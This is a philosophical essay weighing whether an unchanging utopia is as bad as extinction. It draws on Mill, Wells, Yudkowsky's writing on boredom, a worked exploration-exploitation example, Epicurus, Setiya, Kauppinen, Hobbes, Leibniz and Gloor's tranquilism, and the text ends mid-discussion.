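# Is a utopia that never changes as bad as extinction? The case for endless novelty and the case for stable flourishing

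## What the claim says and what would have to be true for it

A steady-state utopia is a lasting world of excellent lives with no new discoveries, creations or kinds of experience. Suppose ten billion people live on a mild, well-kept planet and stay healthy for about ninety years. They fall in love, bring up children, learn the violin, climb mountains, comfort grieving friends, and study the physics that their ancestors completed ten thousand years ago. The concert halls are full every night, and all the music is old. No one is poor, frightened or bored. After another ten thousand years, different people would be living the same sorts of lives, equally well.

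Writers on the long-run future disagree about how good an unchanging utopia would be. Some think it is about the best anyone could hope for. Others think a civilisation that has stopped discovering and creating has lost what made it worth having, and they compare its condition with extinction. The comparison has some basis in the definition of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of them includes permanent stagnation. But both "unchanging" and "as bad as extinction" can mean several things.

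### What stands still

A society's output and population can stop growing, its institutions can stop changing, its knowledge can stop advancing, and its members can run out of new kinds of experience. Any of these can happen without the others.

The classical economists expected growth in wealth to stop eventually, and most of them disliked the prospect. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people would then have little to spare. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), believed this stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition", because people could stop trampling on one another to get ahead. He thought the best state for human nature is one in which no one is poor and no one wants to be richer. He imagined a cap on inheritance, leisure for far more people, and enough wild country left for solitude.

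In Mill's stationary state, capital and population stop growing, but he insisted that this implies "no stationary state of human improvement". Moral and social progress would have as much room as ever, and people would be more likely to improve the Art of Living once they were no longer absorbed in getting ahead. Invention would continue, but it would now shorten the working day. Nor did he expect science to finish. In an earlier chapter of the same book, he described humanity's acquaintance with nature as "still almost in its infancy". So his stationary state is not a steady-state utopia, and his praise for it does not extend to a world whose culture has also stopped changing. He despised the scramble for riches but preferred it to letting human energies "rust and stagnate", which suggests that he would have objected to such a world. But the remark only ranks stagnation as the worse of the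 two, without showing how bad he thought it was.

In *A Modern Utopia*, H. G. Wells (1905) complained that the utopias people planned before Darwin were "perfect and static States" in which one happy generation followed another, all alike, "until the Gods grew weary". He thought a modern utopia had to be "not static but kinetic", a stage in a long ascent, with a flexible political compromise, a changing language and even a logic open to revision. His main reason was that "nothing endures". He argued that human passions and natural forces would break up any fixed order, so there was no use in planning one. This is a claim about what can exist, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that a static world would be splendid if someone managed to build it.

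The dispute over stasis concerns the strictest case, in which knowledge has stopped growing, people create nothing new, and no new kinds of experience arise. Whether output or the laws also stay the same matters little to the dispute.

### Three readings of "as bad as extinction"

Someone who calls the planet of old concerts as bad as extinction could mean any of these:

- The zero-value claim: a steady-state utopia is worth no more than an empty world.
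- The equal-loss claim: a steady-state utopia falls about as far short of the best possible future as extinction does.
- The stopping claim: once a steady-state utopia has run for a while, ending it would lose almost nothing.

*Value is Fragile*, an essay from the blog Overcoming Bias, comes closest to the zero-value claim. It holds that if any one of several dimensions of human value is lost, "the Future becomes null", and its first example is the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The essay is about a future run by minds that lack this desire. The people on the planet may have the desire in full but have nothing new left to find, so applying the essay's conclusion to them requires a further argument. *In Praise of Boredom* makes the weaker claim that losing this desire would mean losing "most of the expected value of the Future". The difference between losing most of that value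 and losing all of it separates the equal-loss claim from the zero-value claim.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, offer a scale for measuring the difference. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future (roughly, how things would go if they went exceptionally well) a value of 1, and use gambles to define the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.4 if it is as good as a 40 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 per cent chance of extinction. The equal-loss claim puts the planet near 0 on this scale. People who accepted it should give up the planet for a slim chance of the best future, even though everyone would probably die. The zero-value claim implies that they should do so for any chance above zero.

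A future can score near 0 on such a scale and still be wonderful. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow, and that the joy and freedom in it would be real. The equal-loss claim can also be true for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies. If value rises in proportion to the resources used well, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what it might have. It would score almost nothing even if its people made new discoveries every day. A fair estimate of the loss due to stasis itself would compare the unchanging world with a changing one that is the same size and lasts as long.

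The stopping claim compares two histories of the same world, one that ends and one that goes on. A person can accept the claim and still believe that the planet's first ten thousand years were magnificent.

### The argument in premises

The case for treating stasis like extinction usually runs along these lines:

1. Once under way, a steady-state utopia contains only repeats.
2. Repeats add no value.
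3. Extinction adds no value.
4. So continuing a steady-state utopia is no better than ending it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only the stopping claim. Suppose a round is a stretch of history long enough for everything the planet has to offer to happen once. If the first round is worth *a* and each later round is worth *r*, the total after *n* rounds is *a* + (*n* − 1)*r*. Premise 2 sets *r* at 0, so the total stays at *a* however long the world lasts, just as if the world had ended after the first round. An empty world is worth 0. The planet would be worth no more than that only if *a* were also 0, and none of the premises bears on *a*, the value of a first round that was full of excellent lives.

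The equal-loss claim needs a different assumption, that the best alternative future keeps producing new things of value for a long time. Suppose every round of the best future of the same size is new and worth *a*. After a thousand rounds, that future is worth 1,000*a*, while the unchanging planet is still worth *a*. The planet then has a thousandth of the best future's value, which is close enough to nothing for the equal-loss claim to hold. If new things run out after three rounds, the planet has a third of the best future's value and the claim fails.

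Premise 2 is stronger than the stopping claim requires. If each round is worth nine tenths of the one before, the total approaches 10*a*, and after fifty rounds everything still to come is worth about a twentieth of *a*, which is close enough to "almost nothing". But if every repeat is worth the same fraction of *a*, whether a half or even a hundredth, the total grows for as long as the world lasts, and ending the world is a serious loss. So the stopping claim depends on whether the value of repeats falls towards zero or settles at some lower level above it. Each of the nine cases that follow tests one premise of this kind.

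### Repeats of what, and for whom

Novelty is the occurrence over time of something not met before, either by a particular person or by anyone. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Margaret Boden (2004) imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it would be perverse to deny that the girl has been imaginative. Boden calls this psychological creativity, which requires only that the idea be new to the person who has it. Historical creativity is the special case in which, so far as anyone knows, no one has had the idea before.

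The planet has no historical novelty left, but every child born there still experiences personal novelty. Each of them hears the great quartets for the first time, and some work out a proof before the teacher gets to it. Premise 1 is therefore true of the planet's history but false of the lives in it. A defender of the argument can reply that only historical novelty counts, but premise 2 then becomes hard to believe, because it implies that the girl's idea added nothing. It would also dismiss most of what people value today, since someone else has already learnt or felt nearly everything a person learns or feels in an ordinary life. If the inhabitants never died, personal novelty might end too. The 342-year-old fictional character Elina Makropulos raises the question of whether their boredom would then be evidence against the value of their lives.

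Another difficulty is deciding how finely to count repeats. No two performances of a quartet are exactly alike, and every friendship on the planet joins two people who never existed before. Only the kinds of things that happen repeat, so premise 1 has to be about kinds, and its defender has to explain why a new friendship should count as a repeat merely because there have been friendships before.

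Variety is the range of different good things a world contains, in whatever order they occur. If the planet had a thousand cuisines and a thousand musical traditions, all of them ancient, it would have enormous variety and no historical novelty. Wells tends to conflate the two. He objects to the old utopias because they are static, but also because they contain "no individualities, but only generalised people", who live among handsome buildings without character. The second objection is to sameness, and a static world could avoid it by being more varied.

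### What novelty would have to be worth

Something has instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to, as a new vaccine is good because it prevents a disease. Something has terminal value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the distinction through a series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. The answers eventually reach something that is good in itself, and everything earlier in the chain is good because it leads there.

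Discovery is clearly useful in the actual world. But the planet has no diseases left to cure and is stipulated to last, so novelty is not needed there as a means to anything else. Anyone who thinks the planet is missing something must hold that novelty is valuable in itself. This is a respectable view, and *Value is Fragile* takes it openly, describing a human demand for "a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake" while granting that the demand is an accident of evolution.

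Premise 2 is a longer step, because it requires that the value of a joyful evening depend on what came before it. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it would keep if it existed alone. Being the first of its kind is not such a property. If Moore is right, an evening in the planet's nine-thousandth year is as good in itself as one in its first year with the same intrinsic properties. Christine Korsgaard's work leaves room for premise 2. She argued that a thing can be good for its own sake partly because of its relations to other things. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people prize for itself on condition that it is useful. Happiness might likewise be good for its own sake on condition that it is fresh. This idea is coherent, but it needs an argument, and the ordinary thought that novelty is good does not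 include it.

The zero-value claim requires a still stronger premise, that no other good counts without ongoing novelty. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, the longest well-known one, includes "adventure and novelty" alongside knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, health, peace and many others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it. Removing novelty would leave the other goods on the list, so the total falls to zero only if they all depend on novelty for their value. A child's happy afternoon on the planet would then be worth nothing, even to the child.

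Arithmetically, this is the difference between adding the parts of a future's value and multiplying them. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors that each average 0.5, the expected value is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile still scores only 0.034. If novelty is one of the factors, a very low score on it makes the product very low, however high the others are. But the factors in the model never reach 0, so neither does the product, and the model leaves open whether novelty is one of the factors.

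*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out to condemn comfortable stasis, but it rates a life as a weighted sum of happiness and meaning. A present-day life scores 0.58, and a life in a future with happiness at 0.95 and meaning down to 0.05 scores 0.41. All these numbers are assumptions, and meaning is not the same thing as novelty, but the essay's bleak future still keeps about 70 per cent of the value of the present. If the two weights sum to one, they must be 0.4 for happiness and 0.6 for meaning, so a life with no meaning at all would still be worth 0.38. If the two scores were multiplied instead, that life would be worth nothing.

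## A civilisation that repeats its best moment for ever

On the planet of old concerts, only the kinds of events repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described something far more repetitive in *In Praise of Boredom* and *Value is Fragile*, both published in January 2009. He imagined beings who share every human value except boredom. They find the most exciting experience there is and repeat it until the end of time. In one version, they are aliens who all play the best level of the best video game anyone has discovered, while machines without consciousness search for a better one. In a later interview, Yudkowsky described an artificial mind, lacking only boredom, that takes the stars apart for raw material and fills the universe with people having the same wonderful moment.

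The players do not suffer, and the thrill never wears off because they cannot get bored. One reader wondered why the moment would be the most exciting one rather than the happiest or the most heroic, and another suggested that it would be whichever moment scored highest on everything people value apart from novelty. That last version is better to think about because it could include affection, courage and beauty, so far as these fit into a moment that keeps restarting, and a dislike of video games would not be enough to explain why someone objected to it.

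Yudkowsky thinks a civilisation that repeats its best moment for ever would have lost nearly all its value, because human beings want "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty" for its own sake. His argument depends heavily on what he means by "mid-level".

### Which repetitions should bore people

People breathe in and out for decades, and no one thinks this makes their lives repetitive. Playing one stage of *Super Mario Brothers* for decades would be repetitive, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky explains the difference by sorting activities into levels.

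Yudkowsky puts breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics at the lowest level. These offer so few possibilities that nobody could avoid repeating them, and everything else a person does depends on them. At the top he puts very general activities such as thinking, which leave room for an immense number of different thoughts and are part of who a person is. A physicist uncovering new laws of nature might get bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, because the procedure is always the same, and decide to believe whatever she reads on an anonymous message board instead. She would be seeking novelty at the wrong level. Particular games, problems and works of art are in between, and he thinks this is where people should want something new.

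Yudkowsky also imagines a conscious chess program that is content to meet new opponents and positions until it can watch its own code run. It then sees that it evaluates positions, sorts the possible moves and extends the best one in exactly the same way in every game. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would spoil everything for him in this way, though he doesn't expect it to. The example poses a problem for him because the games haven't changed. Whether they count as repeats depends on how abstractly someone describes them, so he needs a test for choosing the right description.

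In an earlier essay, *Complex Novelty*, he proposed that an activity is old, and therefore boring, if it teaches a person no insight she didn't already have. *In Praise of Boredom* keeps this test for the middle level, where something is novel if it has a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover. An opponent who forces the player to invent a new strategy counts as novel by this test, but recoloured pixels don't.

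This test measures personal novelty, which the planet's children still have. Yudkowsky writes of insights "not previously possessed", and his test doesn't require them to be new to history. People on the planet could therefore experience mid-level novelty throughout most of a ninety-year life, whereas the players in the loop get none after the first round. Someone could agree with everything Yudkowsky says about the loop and still need a separate reason to care about historical novelty before condemning the planet.

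The test also fits badly with some ordinary pleasures. Readers of the essay pointed out that people may value *not* getting bored at the middle level, for example with a sexual partner or with a desire they consider central to their identity. Interest can also return after a break. Strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first ones, but they don't obviously keep getting worse, and if their value settles well above zero, the stopping claim is false for them.

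Several readers preferred a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with things they do only as a means to something else. No one tires of jumping in *Super Mario Brothers*, because jumping is how the player gets to the end of the stage. The rule also explains why people don't tire of breathing and thinking, without any need for levels. But people could still get bored with things they do for their own sake, such as listening to a favourite quartet, and these are the things that would have to keep their value in an unchanging world.

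### Why an efficient agent stops exploring

An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that boredom is rational. Any agent with a goal has to divide its time between exploration (trying options whose worth it doesn't know) and exploitation (using the best option it has found). An agent that never explored would get stuck with something mediocre. So perhaps every capable mind, whatever it values, will sometimes tire of what it is doing and look elsewhere.

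Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only while exploring is worthwhile. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *exploration vs exploitation*, describes how this works in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The program takes a random action with probability *p* and otherwise takes the best action it knows of. Its first action is pure exploration, because it knows nothing, and *p* falls as it learns.

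A small example shows why *p* should fall. Suppose an agent chooses one activity in each period. The value of an untried activity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it stays the same each time the agent repeats that activity. The best activity so far has a value of *b*, which is more than 1/2.

Trying something new brings in 1/2 on average, so the agent gives up *b* − 1/2 in the period of the trial. In return it may find something better to use afterwards. The new activity beats *b* with probability 1 − *b*, and when it does, it wins by (1 − *b*)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives an expected improvement of (1 − *b*)²/2 in every later period. If *n* periods remain after the trial, one more trial pays only if

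*n*(1 − *b*)²/2 > *b* − 1/2.

At *b* = 0.9, the expected loss from the trial is 0.4 and the expected improvement is 0.005 per period, so more than 80 periods must remain. At *b* = 0.99, the loss is 0.49 and the improvement 0.00005, so more than 9,800 must remain. At *b* = 0.999, more than 998,000 must remain. Planning a series of trials doesn't help. If the next trial isn't worth making, no later one will be, because a failed trial leaves fewer periods in which to use a discovery and a successful one raises *b*.

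An agent with a million periods ahead of it will therefore stop searching when it finds an activity worth about 0.999. The search takes about a thousand trials on average, and the agent spends the remaining 999,000 periods repeating that activity. Yudkowsky tells a similar story about a mind that wants only to make paperclips. It does a lot of research at first, does less as the research yields less, and then spends the rest of time making paperclips by the best method it knows.

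How long the agent explores depends on the payoffs it might find. In the example no payoff can exceed 1, so an agent that has found 0.999 can gain almost nothing more. If payoffs had no ceiling and larger ones were increasingly rare (an exponential distribution with an average of 1), the same reasoning would have the agent explore for roughly a tenth of its million periods before stopping. An agent whose surroundings keep changing may never stop, because its best option can get worse.

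### How a means became an end

In Yudkowsky's account, boredom evolved because it got animals to explore. Human ancestors evolved a feeling rather than an ability to calculate when another trial was worth making, and the feeling persists when there is nothing left to gain. He compares this to sex, which evolved because it leads to children and which people enjoy just as much when they use contraception. People now explore for the sake of exploring, and he says plainly that this is not the most efficient way to find good things. The inefficiency is good evidence for his view. If novelty mattered to people only as a means, they would lose interest in it once they were confident they had found the best option, and many people don't.

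Robin Hanson, the economist who shared the Overcoming Bias blog with Yudkowsky, asked in the comments whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He thought quite a few people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, collecting their pay and status. When they want a new car every year or a promotion every two, he said, it is for the status, and they don't expect to learn anything.

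Someone in the thread replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film whenever they go to the cinema. Their lives look repetitive from a distance, the commenter argued, but none of them plays the same level of the same game every time. That seems right, and it suggests that few people would be content in the loop if they kept their present minds. It gives less support to the idea that people want novelty for its insights, since a different dish for dinner teaches hardly anyone anything and people want one anyway. Another reader defended the learning account, saying he notices something new each time he watches *King Kong*. Someone answered that if "novelty" includes watching the same film over and over, perhaps they needed another word.

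### Would capable minds stay curious anyway?

One critic of *Value is Fragile* argued from biology that minds competing in a changing world will have to keep learning, and so will go on getting bored. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to tolerate extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and few offspring, and to live in varied surroundings where they have to learn. If the critic is right, only a mind with no rivals could repeat its best moment for ever.

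Yudkowsky responded to the general objection in an interview. He agreed that an ideal decision-maker would have a use for a kind of boredom, which would strike the best balance between exploring new options and exploiting known ones, but he said the result would be a future people would regard as boring and worthless. The worked example supports him for a mind with a fixed goal in a settled world, but it doesn't answer the critic, who describes minds whose world never settles. Even so, competition only rewards exploration that helps a mind to win, and sometimes it rewards repetition. A professional poker player, for example, may do best to stick to the strongest known strategy through a year-long losing streak. Exploration driven by competition therefore won't necessarily produce the novelty people enjoy.

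The critic is predicting which minds will survive. If he is right, the loop will probably never happen, but whether it would be bad is a separate question.

Other critics suspect that the loop horrifies people because of its danger. A model in *Against Against Boredom*, a post on the same community's forum, helps explain this suspicion. The model treats a mind as a climber looking for higher ground, whose feelings depend on how fast things are improving, plus a constant *c*. When the climber reaches a peak, improvement stops and only *c* is left. The result is endless bliss if *c* is positive and endless suffering if it is negative. The post puts *c* well below zero for humans, since people suffer greatly from boredom. It compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that deliberately makes wrong moves to escape a peak that may not be the highest.

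If boredom works like this, it protects people from settling too early. Without boredom, the players might not notice a better life or a dying star. People may sense this danger and mistake their unease for a judgement about repetition itself.

We can test whether the horror is a fear of danger by changing the case. In Yudkowsky's alien version, machines without consciousness already do the searching. Suppose they also watch for every threat, never fail, and wake the players if anything better turns up. Some of the horror should go away, but I suspect that for many people some would remain. The remaining horror can't be a reasonable fear of danger, because there is no danger, but it could be a habit of fear that persists even when we stipulate that everyone is safe. Intuitions about a universe that is guaranteed to be safe aren't very reliable, because no one has ever lived in one.

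### Worthless, or only far from the best

In the interview, Yudkowsky said that people would find the players' moment "very worthwhile and exciting to happen once", so the first round has value even on his account. Unless later rounds take value away, the whole loop is worth at least as much as the first round, which an empty universe lacks. The claim that the loop has zero value is therefore false, and his remark that the future "becomes null" can only mean that it is null compared with what it might have been.

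*Value is Fragile* compares the loop with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects no one alive today could understand. Nearly anything would seem negligible beside that, including all of human history so far. The essay doesn't offer readers a choice between the loop and an empty universe, which would test whether repetition is worthless.

The loop also lacks many things besides novelty. It has almost no variety, and a single moment is too short for anyone to grow up, finish a piece of work or stay friends with someone for thirty years. A related complaint, in a comment on *Against Against Boredom*, is that getting rid of boredom would serve people's feelings at the expense of their well-being. If that is what is wrong with the loop, the objection mostly doesn't apply to the planet of old concerts, where people do grow up and keep their friends.

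We can test how much of the trouble comes from repetition by imagining a longer loop. Suppose it lasts a thousand years and contains the rise of a whole civilisation, with its loves, wars and discoveries, before everything starts again and no one remembers. This world repeats just as exactly as the short loop, but it seems much less dreadful, and the longer each round is, the less dreadful it seems. That suggests the original loop seems dreadful largely because the moment it repeats is so short. It doesn't show that the second thousand years are worth as much as the first, or even that they add anything.

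Anyone who thinks that repeating a joy adds no value also has to account for repeated pain. If a civilisation replayed its worst moment for ever, hardly anyone would say that rescuing its people after the first round achieves nothing because the later rounds are only repeats. If repeated agony stays just as bad, why should repeated joy lose all its value? One could answer that happiness might be good only when it is fresh, while pain is bad regardless, but the loop doesn't support that idea. Its people enjoy the ten-thousandth round exactly as much as the first, so if freshness is a matter of how an experience feels, every round is fresh. If freshness is instead a fact about history that no one in the loop can feel, it is hard to see why the value of their happiness should depend on it.

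So the case gives us good reason to think that repeating one moment for ever would be a terrible waste of a universe, but much weaker reason to accept the stopping claim.

### Whom an evolved value binds

When Yudkowsky calls the players' civilisation boring, he means boring by human standards, and he does not think the players are making a mistake by their own. He warns against assuming that every rational mind must share the human kind of boredom, and says that evolved aliens might or might not have acquired something like it.

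Yudkowsky also describes the opposite case, in which aliens with a stricter sense of sameness might look at one day in one person's life and never bother with the rest of humanity, because human history would seem to them like a loop. Human beings would find the aliens' civilisation needlessly chaotic, since its members would never play one game for long enough to get good at it. Each species can rank the other's future below its own, and Yudkowsky offers no neutral standard for deciding which is right. He thinks people should judge by their own values and act on them, because no one else will bring about what they care about.

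Few people think less of concern for children or dislike of pain because evolution produced them, though some will feel that such an origin takes away a value's authority. Yudkowsky reports that once he understood where all his values came from, he felt less ashamed of the ones that seemed provincial. But an evolved origin doesn't justify a value either. One reader of *Value is Fragile* would not much hesitate to edit out the human taste for salt and sugar, as an accident of history. A defender of novelty has to show that valuing it is more like loving one's children than like a taste for salt, and can't do so by explaining how it evolved, since both of those evolved too.

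Speaking of human values as if everyone had the same ones raises a further difficulty. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a lesson that people easily take from Yudkowsky's work: extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. He points out that the theoretical arguments for this lesson are quite general. Without further empirical assumptions, they could apply to the differences between one person's values and another's.

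Boredom is one such difference. Hanson's contented winners and Yudkowsky disagree about how much change a good life needs. A future designed entirely for the winners might seem close to the loop to Yudkowsky, and one designed for him might exhaust them. One commenter described the same disagreement using video games. Some people can enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others always need the new *Final Fantasy*, and the second group's fun will use far more energy. The commenter proposed dividing the resources equally and letting each group enjoy its share for as long as it lasts.

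## Epicurus's garden: contentment that lacks nothing

Epicurus, who taught in a garden on the edge of Athens from about 306 BC, thought a good life needs little more than food, shelter, friends and a correct view of the world. He believed that someone who has these things and no longer fears losing them enjoys the greatest pleasure there is, which no later discovery could improve. If he was right, a utopia that never changes can be as good as any other future.

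His central teachings survive in the Principal Doctrines, a set of short sayings taken from his own writings and, in some cases, those of close associates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were meant to make his philosophy easy to remember. Doctrine 18 holds that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but can't increase. Bread gives a starving man great pleasure, but once he has everything he needs, replacing it with cake changes his pleasure without increasing it. Doctrine 19 adds that endless time holds no more pleasure than limited time, for anyone who measures the limits of pleasure by reason. In *Principal Doctrines, 20*, Epicurus blames the opposite view on the flesh, which "assumes the limits of pleasure to be infinite" and would need infinite time to be satisfied. He says the mind understands the limits of the body's needs, so it can complete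 a life in a limited time. It doesn't reject pleasure, but when death comes it doesn't think it has fallen short of the best life.

Doctrine 18 is very useful to a defender of stable flourishing. It implies that new quartets would give people on the planet of old concerts more variety but no more pleasure, since they already lack nothing. Doctrine 19 is riskier for the defender, because if more time adds no pleasure, it is unclear why the planet should last another ten thousand years.

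### Why a contented person is better off than a corpse

The Cyrenaics, a rival school that also took pleasure to be the good, found Epicurus's limit on pleasure ridiculous. They thought he had confused the greatest pleasure with the condition of a dead man. In *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, Voorhoeve (2018) defends him by looking more closely at the two kinds of pleasure Epicurus recognised.

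Moving pleasures come from satisfying a desire, such as eating when hungry or spending time with friends when one wants company. Static pleasure is the stable condition of being free from pain and worry. Voorhoeve argues that this condition also includes enjoyments a corpse can't have, so the Cyrenaics are wrong to compare it to the condition of a corpse. A person in this condition feels safe, and she can become absorbed in a piece of cheese, a conversation or a beautiful sky because nothing distracts her. She also enjoys having control over her life and takes some pride in having reasoned her way out of her fears. Little of Epicurus's writing survives, and Voorhoeve doesn't claim that Epicurus held this view in every detail.

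To reach this condition, Epicurus advised people to sort their desires. They should keep those needed for health and peace of mind, such as the desires for food and friendship. They can enjoy luxuries when they're available, as long as they don't mind going without. And they should get rid of desires that rest on false beliefs, such as wanting to stay alive for fear of punishment in the underworld. Most of this is easy on the planet, because food, company and safety are always available. But no one there can satisfy the desire to be the first to discover something, so Epicurus would presumably advise people to lose that desire or not mind if it goes unmet.

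Someone who values novelty will say that this only adapts people to a poor situation. Voorhoeve acknowledges a similar drawback, which is that Epicurean tranquillity requires people to avoid committing seriously to projects that may well fail or caring deeply about anyone who is likely to come to harm. Many of us would rather accept some distress than live like that. The planet, where people climb mountains and comfort grieving friends, is less Epicurean than the garden in this respect, and probably better.

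Doctrine 18 is also hard to accept as a claim about how intense pleasure can get, because plenty of people with no unmet needs have enjoyed one evening more than another. Voorhoeve avoids this problem by taking the "greatest" pleasures to be the ones that make up a complete and best life, regardless of their intensity. This reading makes the doctrine more believable, but it also makes it a judgement about what a life needs, which someone who thinks a life needs discovery will reject.

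### Why an evening with a friend doesn't use up the friendship

When John Stuart Mill was twenty, long before he praised the stationary state, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He had devoted himself to reforming the world, and when he realised that he wouldn't be happy, he fell into a depression. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a joy that "had no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and would therefore survive the removal of life's greater evils. Setiya (2014) discusses the episode in *The Midlife Crisis* and sees the same thought in Aristotle, who believed that fighting wars and running states can't be the highest human activities because they aim at some further happiness. If relieving suffering were the only thing worth doing, people would have no worthwhile activity left once it was gone.

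In *Metaphysics* IX.6, Aristotle also drew a distinction that helps explain which activities remain. Some actions are processes aimed at an end they haven't yet reached. For example, someone who is building a house has not yet built it. Other activities are complete at every moment, so they don't need a later moment to make them a success. A person who sees has already seen, and a person who understands has already understood. Aristotle puts living well in this second group.

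Setiya's modern version borrows two terms from linguistics. A telic activity, such as walking home or writing an essay, aims at a point where it is finished. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk, has no such point, so people can stop doing it but can't complete it. Setiya thinks a life built mainly around telic activities is flawed, because success removes each valued project from it. It is "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". Living for ever would only lengthen the list of finished projects. He recommends caring more about atelic activities, or about the atelic side of one's projects. For example, a philosopher might write essays in order to do philosophy, rather than to get essays finished.

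Friendship is atelic in this sense. Two friends who talk until midnight haven't brought their friendship any closer to completion. As Setiya told MIT News in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, hanging out with friends isn't a project that people exhaust by doing it. Contemplation is atelic too. For Aristotle, it meant reflecting on the structure of a world one already understands, and was possible only once inquiry was complete. So if people on the planet study physics that their ancestors finished ten thousand years ago, Aristotle wouldn't think they had missed the best part.

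This weakens the premise that repeats add no value. The premise is plausible for some telic activities. If all a man wants is to have visited Paris, a second visit gives him nothing. But it is misleading to call tonight's conversation a repeat of last week's, because last week's didn't complete anything. The friends are continuing the same activity, and each part can be worthwhile in the same way as the one before.

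The distinction doesn't show that anyone will go on enjoying the conversation, because an activity can lack a built-in end and still become tedious. It also doesn't show that people can do without projects altogether. Setiya admits that we can't simply spend time with friends, because we have to do something with them, such as watch a film or play a game.

Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, raises a more serious objection. He imagines a slacker who gives up all his projects to smoke weed, walk aimlessly and hang out with the lads until he dies. Kauppinen finds such a life repetitive and futile. The slacker still achieved nothing, even though he never set out to achieve anything. Kauppinen also doubts that the atelic side of a project can be worth much if the project itself is pointless. A philosopher, for example, can't take a puzzle seriously while believing that it makes no difference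 whether she solves it.

Kauppinen's own solution is more favourable to the planet. He describes projects that people can do well or badly but never finish, such as bringing up children, governing a country, or running a dog shelter. Lisa, a volunteer who looks after abandoned dogs well for twenty years, has a point to her life even though the work never ends. Her work has value only while somebody keeps doing it, and Kauppinen thinks friendship has value of this kind too. The planet has parents, friends and musicians who keep old traditions alive. It also has the other thing he values, projects that build on one another, because a child who struggles with her first violin lesson may play in a quartet thirty years later. The civilisation as a whole has stopped progressing, but his argument doesn't require such progress for a meaningful life. His objection is a good one against the slacker,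 but it mostly doesn't apply to a steady-state utopia.

### Hobbes and Leibniz on why happiness has to keep moving

Thomas Hobbes rejected the ancient ideal of a mind at rest. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he denied that there is any greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers described. He thought happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to another, in which getting the first is only a step toward the next. He wrote that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped.

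His reasoning is partly about insecurity. People want to enjoy things in the future as well as now, so they try to secure the means. Even someone content with moderate power has to seek more, because otherwise he can't be sure of keeping what he has. This describes life among rivals well, but on the planet nobody threatens anyone's food or home.

Hobbes's other point, that living involves wanting, is true on the planet as well. People there get hungry, look forward to concerts and miss their friends. Their desires move from one object to the next all day and start again in the morning. This is continual progress in Hobbes's sense, and it doesn't require anything new to happen in history. Hobbes gives us reason to reject a world without desire, but people in a steady-state utopia can still have desires.

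In section 18 of *Principles of Nature and Grace* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote that our happiness must consist in perpetual progress to new pleasures and new perfections. It will never be, and shouldn't be, a complete joy that leaves nothing to desire and makes the mind dull. He was writing about the happiness of people who love God. Because God is infinite, they can never know him completely, so their progress never ends.

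The worry about dullness concerns an effect on the mind. People who live for ninety years and meet most things for the first time may never suffer from it, and technology might prevent it in those who live much longer. Leibniz's demand for new perfections is harder to answer. If there is always a higher perfection to reach, Doctrine 18 is wrong about the limit, and a world that keeps progressing could eventually become far better than one that has stopped. But if goodness has a limit and the planet is near it, progress can add only a little. Leibniz could appeal to an infinite God to argue that there is no limit. Someone who doesn't believe in one needs another reason to think that the goods of a future civilisation are unlimited, and people's enjoyment of progress isn't enough to show this.

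### When nobody is there to want anything

The case for contentment looks good so far, but some versions of it prove too much. One is Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017), which draws on Buddhism as well as Epicurus. Gloor defines a craving as a consciously experienced need to change something about one's current experience. On his view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving, and the more strongly she craves a change, the worse the moment is.

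It follows that quiet contentment and ecstasy are equally good, so long as both are free of craving. Most people would choose pizza over potatoes, but Gloor points out that a hungry person absorbed in a plate of potatoes may not be thinking about pizza at all, and to that person the meal lacks nothing. In another of Gloor's examples, someone is lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning when he learns that he could have the most intense pleasure of his life. To get it he must walk through the cold for a minute, and after two hours he will go back to sleep and forget everything. Gloor thinks it is fine for him to stay in bed.

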